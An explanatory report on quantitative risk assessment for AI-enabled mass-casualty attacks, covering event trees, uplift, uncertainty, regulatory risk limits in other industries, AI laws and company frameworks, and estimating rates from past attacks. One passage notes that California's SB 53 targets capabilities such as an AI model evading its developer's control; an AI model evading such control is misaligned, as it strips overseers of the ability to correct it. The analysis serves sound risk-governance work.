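# Quantitative Risk Assessment of Rare Mass-Casualty Attacks and Its Limits

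## What a quantitative risk assessment is made of

Quantitative risk assessment is a structured way to identify what can go wrong and estimate, in numbers, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries developed its methods in the mid-twentieth century, and the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants, first applied them on a large scale. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used them to assess terrorism with biological weapons. The newest proposed use is for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from the developers of the most advanced models, but that nobody has agreed on what that is.

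Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. Someone might use the model to help carry out a mass-casualty attack, meaning a deliberate attack that kills or injures many people. The regulator will allow the release only if it adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people. This limit is hypothetical. To judge whether the model meets it, the regulator must know what kind of quantity "1 in 10,000 a year" is and how to estimate it.

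### Three questions and a curve

Quantitative risk assessments usually start from the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which divides risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? An analyst answers with a list of scenarios, each with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list. Each scenario is really a category, such as an attack that kills about 1,000 people by any route. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice.

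The table below gives two such lists. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each risk produces at most one event a year.

| Deaths in the event | Frequent risk: yearly chance, out of 10,000 | Frequent risk: chance of at least this many deaths | Rare risk: yearly chance, out of 10,000 | Rare risk: chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,091 | 100 | 119 |
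| 1,000 | 90 | 91 | 10 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths per year | 20 | | 20 | |

Expected harm is the sum of probability times severity over all the rows. The frequent risk gives 10 + 9 + 1 + 0 and the rare risk gives 1 + 1 + 8 + 10, so both total 20 deaths a year. The "at least" columns add up the chances from the bottom row upward. An exceedance curve plots these totals against the number of deaths, showing the yearly chance of an event at least that deadly. The tail is the far end of the distribution, which contains the rare and very large events.

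The two risks have the same expected harm but very different tails. The frequent risk has the higher curve at 100 and 1,000 deaths, and the rare risk has the higher curve at 10,000 and above. Kaplan and Garrick thought that in such a case nobody can readily call one risk bigger than the other. For this reason they disliked the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred "probability and consequence". The average is a good summary for a decision maker who cares only about the long-run number of deaths, but *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) notes that it is not enough for one who gives extra weight to the extremes. The regulator's limit applies to the tail, where the rare risk is exactly at the limit and the frequent risk, with the same 20 expected deaths, is well below it.

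A list of scenarios is never complete, as critics of the Reactor Safety Study stressed. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind had yet happened. This includes omitted scenarios in the total risk, but the estimate is more reassuring when the record is longer. Decades of reactor operation without a surprise are some evidence that surprises at reactors are rare, whereas a new AI model has no years of use to draw on.

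### Event trees and fault trees

Few people can judge the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000, but they may be better at judging the steps that lead up to it. An event tree is a diagram that splits an event into successive steps, each with a probability given the steps before it. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) defines a scenario as one path through the tree, from the first event to a final one, and its probability as the product of the probabilities along that path. The department's tree had 17 stages.

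A tree for the regulator might have four steps, again with invented numbers. Each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that a group attempts such an attack, a 1 in 10 chance that a group which tries obtains the means, a 1 in 2 chance that it then acts before anyone stops it, and a 1 in 50 chance that the attack, once under way, kills at least 100,000 people. The product is 1 in 20,000 a year. If the AI model raises the chance of obtaining the means from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10, the product rises to 3 in 20,000. The added chance is 2 in 20,000, which is exactly the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000. An increase in someone's ability to do a task that comes from access to an AI model is called uplift. Uplift at several steps multiplies, so if the model also tripled the number of attempts, the product would be 9 in 20,000 and the added chance would be four times the limit.

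A fault tree runs the other way, from the unwanted outcome back to the combinations of causes that could bring it about. The analyst joins causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. For example, if a group could obtain the means by either of two independent routes, with chances of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Analysts often use fault trees to supply the probabilities for the branches of an event tree.

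Much of the literature reduces all this to a product of three terms. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, give the common expression for terrorism risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, times the consequences if it does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use nearly the same terms for AI: attempts per year, chance of success and harm per success. They calculate the product with and without AI and take the difference.

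A tree includes only the branches that analysts thought to add. This weakness is tolerable for a reactor, whose pumps and valves are known. Jackson and colleagues consider it serious for AI systems, because the classical methods assume that analysts can specify most ways a system can fail in advance, and that assumption does not fit a general-purpose model in open-ended use well.

### Chance, ignorance and degrees of belief

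Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. Paté-Cornell illustrates the difference with a die. The next throw of a die known to be fair is uncertain only because of chance. If the die may be loaded, there is also epistemic uncertainty, because the chance of a six is unknown. A thousand practice throws would largely settle whether the die is loaded, but they would not help predict the next throw of a fair one. In the regulator's case, the uncertainty about the yearly rate of attacks is epistemic. Even if the regulator knew that rate, whether an attack occurs next year would still be a matter of chance.

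Analysts partly choose where to draw the line, as staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledge in their guide to the subject. An attack looks random to an analyst who cannot see the plans, but it is hardly random to the people planning it.

"Probability" also has two meanings. It can mean a long-run frequency, the share of trials in which something happens, which people can in principle measure by running the trials. It can also mean a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick connected the two using the example of a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They defined "probability 0.632" as the confidence a person has that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. Someone who is equally confident that a horse will win a race gives that outcome a probability of 0.632.

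For an attack that has never happened, an estimate can only be a degree of belief, because there is no series of trials to count. Readers can mistake a yearly figure such as "1 in 10,000 a year" for a measured rate. The NRC staff call the corresponding average wait of 10,000 years a theoretical concept. The yearly figure is useful because it can be converted to other periods (about 1 in 1,000 over ten years) and combined with other probabilities.

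Degrees of belief need not be arbitrary. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with exactly the same information must assign the same probability. Actual experts fall well short of this. Ezell and colleagues describe a US intelligence estimate of 1951 in which Sherman Kent and his co-authors agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against, though they had presumably read much the same evidence. Giving the odds in the estimate would have shown readers this disagreement, even though it would not have resolved it.

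An analyst can also express belief about a rate. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, calls this the "probability of frequency" format and considers it the most useful one. The analyst imagines the same situation repeated many times, so that a true frequency exists, and spreads belief over the values it might have. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the AI model adds 1 in 100,000 a year, and gives a 10% chance that it adds 1 in 1,000. The average, weighted by belief, is about 1.1 in 10,000. The model therefore exceeds the limit, even though the assessor is 90% sure that the true figure is a tenth of the limit.

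Nuclear regulators meet the same effect. In an example from NRC staff, an assessor is 90% confident that a plant's rate of core damage is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. The staff assume a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, so the median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times as high because the higher possible rates pull it up. The agency's guidance compares the mean with its limits. So a regulator who sets a limit of "no more than 1 in 10,000" must also specify whether it applies to the mean, the median or something more cautious.

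### A severity cut-off, a risk threshold and a capability threshold

An exceedance curve has deaths on one axis and yearly chance on the other. A severity cut-off marks a point on the deaths axis only, so it defines which events count but not how often people will tolerate them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, use such a cut-off. According to Anterola and colleagues, these laws define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's cut-off for "severe harm" is higher, at thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does not credit OpenAI with a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because OpenAI attaches no probability to any specific risk.

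A risk threshold is a limit on tolerable harm that must specify both probability and severity, such as the regulator's 100,000 deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year. Small changes of wording matter a good deal. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. That is also 1 in 10,000, but acquiring a weapon comes well before killing 100,000 people with it. In the invented event tree above, the two remaining steps have chances of 1 in 2 and 1 in 50, so the same increase would add 1 in a million to the probability of the deaths.

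The word "added" also needs a definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations now assess marginal risk, the difference from some baseline, and that AI developers choose different baselines. If the baseline includes every earlier model, ten successive releases could each add half of what the regulator allows and all pass, even though together they raised the total chance by five times the limit.

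A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which stated safeguards become due, so it lies on neither axis. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model is in the "High" category for cyber risk if it can automate cyber operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets. Developers mostly rely on such thresholds because testing a model's abilities is far easier than estimating deaths. But ability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues note that it omits, among other things, how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared.

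### What makes the regulator's case hard

No terrorist group has ever killed 100,000 people in one attack, so the regulator has no historical frequency to use. Analysts of the first nuclear plants had a similar problem, which they partly solved by using data from elsewhere. Paté-Cornell recalls that the best available data came from the reactors in US Navy submarines. The regulator can use data from smaller attacks and from failed ones, but it is doubtful that these resemble the feared attack as closely as a submarine's reactor resembles a power station's.

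Unlike a pump, an attacker acts deliberately. Attackers may watch the defences and change their plans, which changes the probabilities on the branches. Ezell and colleagues think estimates are still possible, and advise basing them on today's defences and motives, then redoing them when the defences change. They concede that the probability of an attack is the hardest term to estimate, and that experts find it much easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to put an absolute probability on either. A ranking would be some help to a regulator dividing up a defence budget, but it cannot show whether a model stays under 1 in 10,000.

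Finally, the worst outcomes make up much of the total. In the table, the event with 100,000 deaths accounts for half of the rare risk's expected harm, and there is a 99.7% chance that thirty years of records would contain no such event. An error in its probability also changes the total the most. If the analyst has set the chance of the 100-death event at a third of its true value, the true expected harm is 22 deaths a year instead of 20. The same mistake for the 100,000-death event makes it 40.

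## Choosing the harm to count and the level to tolerate

Setting the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year takes more than estimates. Someone has to decide which harm counts, over what period and where, whose activity is responsible, and how often is too often. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft have made such decisions for decades, so the 1 in 10,000 limit can be compared with theirs.

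### What to count

Deaths are relatively easy to measure, which is a good reason to start with them. But a limit on deaths alone would not cover an attack that injures half a million people and kills few. The regulator could add separate limits for injuries and economic damage, or convert every harm into money, which means putting a price on a life. The regulator could also limit the chance of an earlier event, such as a terrorist group acquiring a weapon. Koessler and colleagues observe that this chance is usually easier to estimate, but that deciding what chance is tolerable is even harder.

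A single severity cut-off is simple but somewhat crude. A model can make attacks that kill 90,000 people much more likely without breaking the regulator's limit. The alternative is a limit line, which sets a tolerable frequency for every number of deaths. The whole exceedance curve must stay below this line, so analysts have to estimate all of it instead of one point.

Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit on harm within twelve months of release could leave out the attack it was meant to cover. The regulator's yearly limit avoids this problem only if the assessment also covers the later years in which the model could still help someone build a weapon. Koessler and colleagues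 also doubt that the limit can apply to a single country, since the companies sell their services worldwide.

A regulator must also decide when a harm counts as caused by AI. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the act. Koessler and colleagues treat this test as a minimum for AI, and think a regulator may need to narrow it further, for example to direct effects such as misuse. Under the but-for test, an attack does not count if the attacker consulted the model but would have managed just as well without it, so the regulator is measuring added risk rather than total risk. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one. They insist on measuring it in absolute amounts, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

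The last choice is between individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies, and societal risk, the chance that many people die in one event. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, illustrates how the two can differ with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year if the maker sells 1,000 cars and 100 a year if it sells 10 million, though the risk to each owner is the same.

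For the regulator the gap is much wider. Suppose the model is exactly at the limit and every attack kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is then 10 deaths a year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 800 million for each of the world's 8 billion people. Many regulators regard an individual risk of 1 in a million a year as acceptable. The model's risk would be 800 times lower than that, so only a societal limit would constrain it.

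### How established fields set their limits

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission came to adopt its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Under two qualitative goals, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The same fraction applies to deaths from cancer among people within 10 miles.

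Both objectives limit individual risk. In 1980, the agency's advisory committee proposed limits on total deaths, with slightly more weight for accidents that cause many early deaths. The Commission left such limits out of its final objectives, so the best-known safety goals in the field set no numerical limit for accidents that kill thousands.

The 1986 statement also gave no number for damage to the reactor core. The Commission gave one in June 1990, when it called a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". It told its staff not to impose such benchmarks as requirements, and considered risk estimates still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The benchmark equals the regulator's limit, but it applies to a much earlier step in an accident. For a large release of radioactive material, the Commission's proposed guideline was 1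 in a million a year, and even a large release would not necessarily cause anywhere near 100,000 deaths.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace and industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the case of Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. The limit therefore extends a political judgement about one place to other sites. HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

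HSE also sets limits on the risk to individuals. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE still presented the document as its decision-making process in July 2024.

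The Netherlands uses a limit line for societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk. According to TU Delft, the yearly chance of an accident with at least *n* deaths at one facility should stay below 0.001 divided by *n* squared. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must therefore be 100 times rarer. If the line fell in simple proportion, they would need to be only ten times rarer, and one accident with 1,000 deaths would count the same as 1,000 accidents with one death each. The usual argument for the steeper line is that the public minds the single large accident more.

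Whether a limit should reflect this aversion is disputed, and Dutch policy is inconsistent on the question. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that Dutch cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally. In Britain, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, told inspectors to extend the 50-death criterion in simple proportion and mentioned research questioning explicit aversion to scale.

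In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Sassofia (2024), a firm that trains aviation staff, reproduces the reasoning in the European guidance, which began with a target of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for the whole aircraft. Nobody could check this target until engineers had analysed every system together, so officials assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same derivation. If an aircraft had 100 such conditions, each exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a year.

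No regulator in these four fields treats its number as an automatic pass or fail. The American core damage figure is a benchmark, and HSE says its criteria are guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Dutch authorities may approve a facility whose risk is above the line if they justify it, and they must justify the risk even below the line. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance, describes one acceptable way to comply and has no force of law. A regulator who blocked an AI model because its estimated risk was 1.1 in 10,000 would be using the number more rigidly than any of them.

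### Carrying the British criterion to 100,000 deaths

HSE's criterion tolerates a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, and 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times as many. If the tolerated frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, dividing by 2,000 gives 1 in 10 million a year. If it falls with the square of the number, dividing by 4 million gives 1 in 20 billion a year. The table compares these figures with the Dutch line.

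| Yearly limit | 50 deaths or more | 1,000 deaths or more | 100,000 deaths or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| British criterion, in proportion to deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| British criterion, with the square of deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| Dutch line, per facility | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| The regulator's limit (hypothetical) | none | none | 1 in 10,000 |

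The regulator's limit is 1,000 times looser than the proportional British figure and 2 million times looser than the squared one.

The comparison is a little unfair, because HSE's criterion covers a single industrial site and people use an AI model all over the world. One way to allow for this is to count how many sites, each at its own limit, would together reach 1 in 10,000 a year. Under the proportional rule, it takes 1,000 sites. A regulator who thinks that one model brings as much benefit as 1,000 major chemical works could therefore defend the limit. Under the squared rule, the model would have to bring as much benefit as 2 million sites, which is much harder to believe.

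The extrapolation also goes well beyond anything HSE had in mind. The 1984 accident at Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 3,000 people, according to TU Delft, and 100,000 is more than thirty times that. Even within the range of industrial accidents, regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency for 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A regulator looking to copy another field's societal limit can find a precedent for almost any number in that range, but none nearly as loose as 1 in 10,000 for 100,000 deaths.

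### How permitted risks add up

Permitted risks add up across developers as well as across successive releases. If ten developers each release a model that adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, together they add about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 1% over a decade.

This sum assumes that each model creates its own additional attacks. If the ten models are interchangeable, an attacker needs only one, and the total is smaller. But removing any one model would then change almost nothing, so each developer can truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk compared with a world that contains the other nine. All ten pass, and no developer's assessment counts the risk they create together. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related danger, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

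Some companies have written such comparisons into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found "marginal risk" clauses in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic that let them judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small.

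A relative limit does not help with successive releases. Suppose the rule allows each new model to raise the existing risk by 20%. After ten models, the risk has grown by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2. In the invented event tree, the chance of an attack with 100,000 deaths was 1 in 20,000 a year before any model. The first model would add 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the regulator's limit, and the tenth would add about half the limit. Each model would stay within both the absolute and relative limits, but together they would add 2.6 in 10,000, which is 2.6 times the absolute limit.

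Other fields deal with this by setting a total first and then dividing it. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is a hundredth of the target for the whole aircraft. TU Delft shows how the Dutch line for one facility follows from a national limit spread over 1,000 installations. Advisers to the US nuclear regulator supported a principle that no single issue or type of accident should use up more than about 10% of any numerical objective. Separate limits can also be merged. US regulators of rocket launches replaced limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total.

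The AI regulator could likewise set 1 in 10,000 for all models together and allot each of ten developers 1 in 100,000. It would have to cut the shares whenever a new developer arrived, and decide whether a developer's next model gets a new share or counts against the existing one. It could also measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as the world before any of them. That would stop the slow build-up, but the baseline would become harder to estimate each year as it moved further into the past.

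### The proposal to set risk thresholds for AI

The current debate about such limits for AI goes back largely to 2024. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or in other ways. Koessler and colleagues then argued in detail for limits on risk itself, though they did not want those limits alone to decide whether a model is released.

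They propose that a regulator, or failing that a company, should first state how much risk is too much. Analysts then map how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers test their models against it. In the invented event tree, the regulator would need a test that shows whether a model can triple a group's chance of obtaining the means.

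Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A risk threshold applies to the harm itself rather than a proxy. A company can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it is less likely to accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to declare an estimate acceptable after seeing it. The company can still choose the cheapest way to meet the limit.

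Koessler and colleagues' main objection to their own proposal is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To address this, they suggest that regulators check the figures, or that separate assessors each estimate one step without seeing how it affects the total. Critics also argue that a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has too many consequences for its makers to answer for. Koessler and colleagues accept the difficulty but think the response should be to state clearly which effects count.

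They conclude that companies should, for now, base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, with risk thresholds helping to set them. This seems right for a limit as loose as the regulator's, but it is hard to apply with a stricter one. At the proportional British figure of 1 in 10 million, the event tree would let a model raise the chance of obtaining the means from 10% to at most 10.02%. It is hard to imagine a test that could detect such a small change. A regulator who adopted that figure would in practice have to forbid any measurable uplift at that step, or rely on safeguards outside the model.

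Koessler and colleagues find that regulators have used three methods to set the level of risk to tolerate: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most have copied other industries. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need the third method because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, but there are few models to follow. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should accompany each expected death, and measured that benefit by company revenues. Revenues would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. Weighing costs against benefits also requires deciding how cautious to be when the estimates are poor, and Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety for irreversible harms. They would rather leave these judgements to regulators than to companies, since most of the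 harm would fall on people outside the companies.

### What laws and companies now state

The laws passed since then define how severe a harm must be but not how probable. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with such a model will "materially contribute" to harm above the cut-off of 50 people or $1 billion. It focuses on certain dangerous capabilities, such as assisting in the creation of a biological weapon or evading the developer's control, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

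The cut-off fell while the bill was before the legislature, from more than 100 people in an early California Assembly committee analysis to more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis. The final number is almost the same as HSE's, but California doesn't pair it with a frequency, as HSE does with 1 in 5,000 a year. The definition also treats an incident that seriously injures 51 people the same as one that kills 100,000.

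When New York's RAISE Act was still a bill, it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This standard was narrower than California's, but it also set no numerical threshold for probability.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, so the companies could still set a probability themselves. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve of these companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median overall score was 18%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. No company expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability or documented how it chose the level of risk it would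 accept.

Some companies were fairly specific about severity. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and Meta listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. The graders' demand for a product of severity and probability is open to question, since the product alone would not distinguish the frequent risk from the rare one in the earlier table. But companies could have stated the two separately, and none did. The grades also cover only what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do.

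Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared what the companies say about cyberattacks and found mostly capability thresholds. Phrases like "meaningful uplift" are common. Magic, a developer of AI coding tools, is one of the few companies that mention likelihood. One of its thresholds is crossed if a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, given the model, three months and $1 million of computing, has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Readers could disagree about the probability that phrase implies as widely as Sherman Kent's colleagues did about "a serious possibility".

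## Estimating frequency from the record of past attacks

The simplest way to estimate how often something happens is to count how often it has happened. No terrorist group or other non-state attacker has killed 100,000 people in one attack in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War, so the count for attacks of that size is zero. A count of zero still provides some evidence about frequency, and the thousands of smaller attacks provide more.

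Past attacks can only show the baseline, which is the yearly chance of an attack without the new AI model. The regulator's limit applies to the chance that the model adds, but this depends on the baseline. If the model would double the yearly chance of an attack, it adds an amount equal to the baseline, so it passes only if the baseline is no more than 1 in 10,000. If it would triple the chance, as in the invented event tree, it adds twice the baseline, so the baseline can be no more than 1 in 20,000.

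### What 80 years without an event can show

If the yearly chance of such an attack were 10%, the odds against 80 years in a row without one would be more than 4,000 to 1. At 3.7% a year, the chance of 80 such years is 5%. Statisticians call 3.7% the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate that chance would be less than 5%. For *n* years without an attack, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a particular side effect. A common shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of years, which gives 3.75% here.

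The 3.7% figure is an upper bound, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. It is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate could be far lower. The same mistake can happen with drug side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to monitoring drug safety, notes that a drug may still have a side effect that nobody in the trials suffered, but warns that the rule of three can make such a side effect look more common than it is.

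To estimate a yearly chance from a record with no events, an analyst has to assume how plausible each value was beforehand. Laplace's rule of succession treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* years with no event, it puts the chance for the next year at 1/(*n* + 2), which for 80 years is 1 in 82, or 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values near 0 and near 100%, and the estimate becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1), or 0.6%. The two estimates differ by a factor of two only because of the starting assumption. Both are at least 60 times the regulator's limit.

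The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. After one quiet year, the rule gives a 33% chance of an event in the next year if the analyst counts in years, but 48% if in months. The unit hardly matters after 80 quiet years, but it would matter a great deal for a technology that has been used for only a year or two. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a modification to correct this.

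In the online discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, one contributor objects that the rule typically overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it starts from a 50% chance in the first period. Laplace knew that the rule suits only someone who knows nothing else about the matter. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The regulator also knows more than the count, for instance that killing 100,000 people is very hard and that few groups have wanted to.

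The record is too short to distinguish well between the rates that matter. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of 80 years without an attack would be 92%. If it were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 99%. The record fits both rates almost equally well, though one is ten times the other. To show at the same 95% standard that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the regulator would need about 30,000 years without an attack, roughly six times as long as people have kept written records.

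### Which past attacks to count

Chemical and biological weapons could in principle kill very large numbers of people, so past attacks with them seem relevant to estimating frequency. There have been few, and the best known have little in common. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with money and trained scientists, tried to use biological agents several times in the early 1990s without any known deaths. In 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory.

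Suppose these three were the only relevant attacks of the past 40 years or so, leaving aside Aum's failures. Counting all of them gives a rate of 7.5% a year. Counting only the biological attacks gives 5%, and counting only those that also killed someone gives 2.5%. With a threshold of 100 deaths, the count is zero.

An analyst who estimates frequency from past cases must choose a reference class, the set of cases to count. The reference class problem is that every event belongs to many such sets, and the data do not show which is right. A narrow class contains cases that resemble the feared attack, but few of them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studies the risk that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. None of the three attacks fits that description, so Righetti builds reference classes from other domains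 and combines them with case studies and expert judgement.

A wide class of attacks includes plenty of cases, but most of them are bombings and shootings that killed a handful of people. To estimate from these how often an attack would kill 100,000 people, the analyst needs a regular relation between the size of attacks and their frequency.

### Fitting a heavy tail

Death tolls from terrorist attacks vary far more widely around their average than adult heights do, since no adult is five times as tall as the average. Most deadly attacks kill a few people, but those of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000, about six times as many as the next largest attack in one widely used database. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

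The most common model of a heavy tail is the power law, in which the density, or relative frequency of attacks with *x* deaths, is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is called the exponent. The chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is then proportional to *x*^−(α − 1), so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If α is 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are 10^1.4, or about 25, times as rare as attacks that kill at least 10. The ratio is the same between 100,000 deaths and 10,000, so an analyst can measure the exponent on common attacks and apply it to rare ones.

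Real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum size, if at all, so the analyst must decide where the tail starts. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a methods paper that the computer scientist Aaron Clauset co-wrote, explains that starting too low distorts the exponent, because the fit then includes attacks that do not follow the law, while starting too high discards good data. One solution is to try many starting points and keep the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data.

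Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this method to 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They wanted to know whether an attack as deadly as 11 September was an outlier or fit the pattern of the others. They counted 11 September as 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York, and removed it from the data before fitting. The best-fitting tail started at 10 deaths and had an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1.

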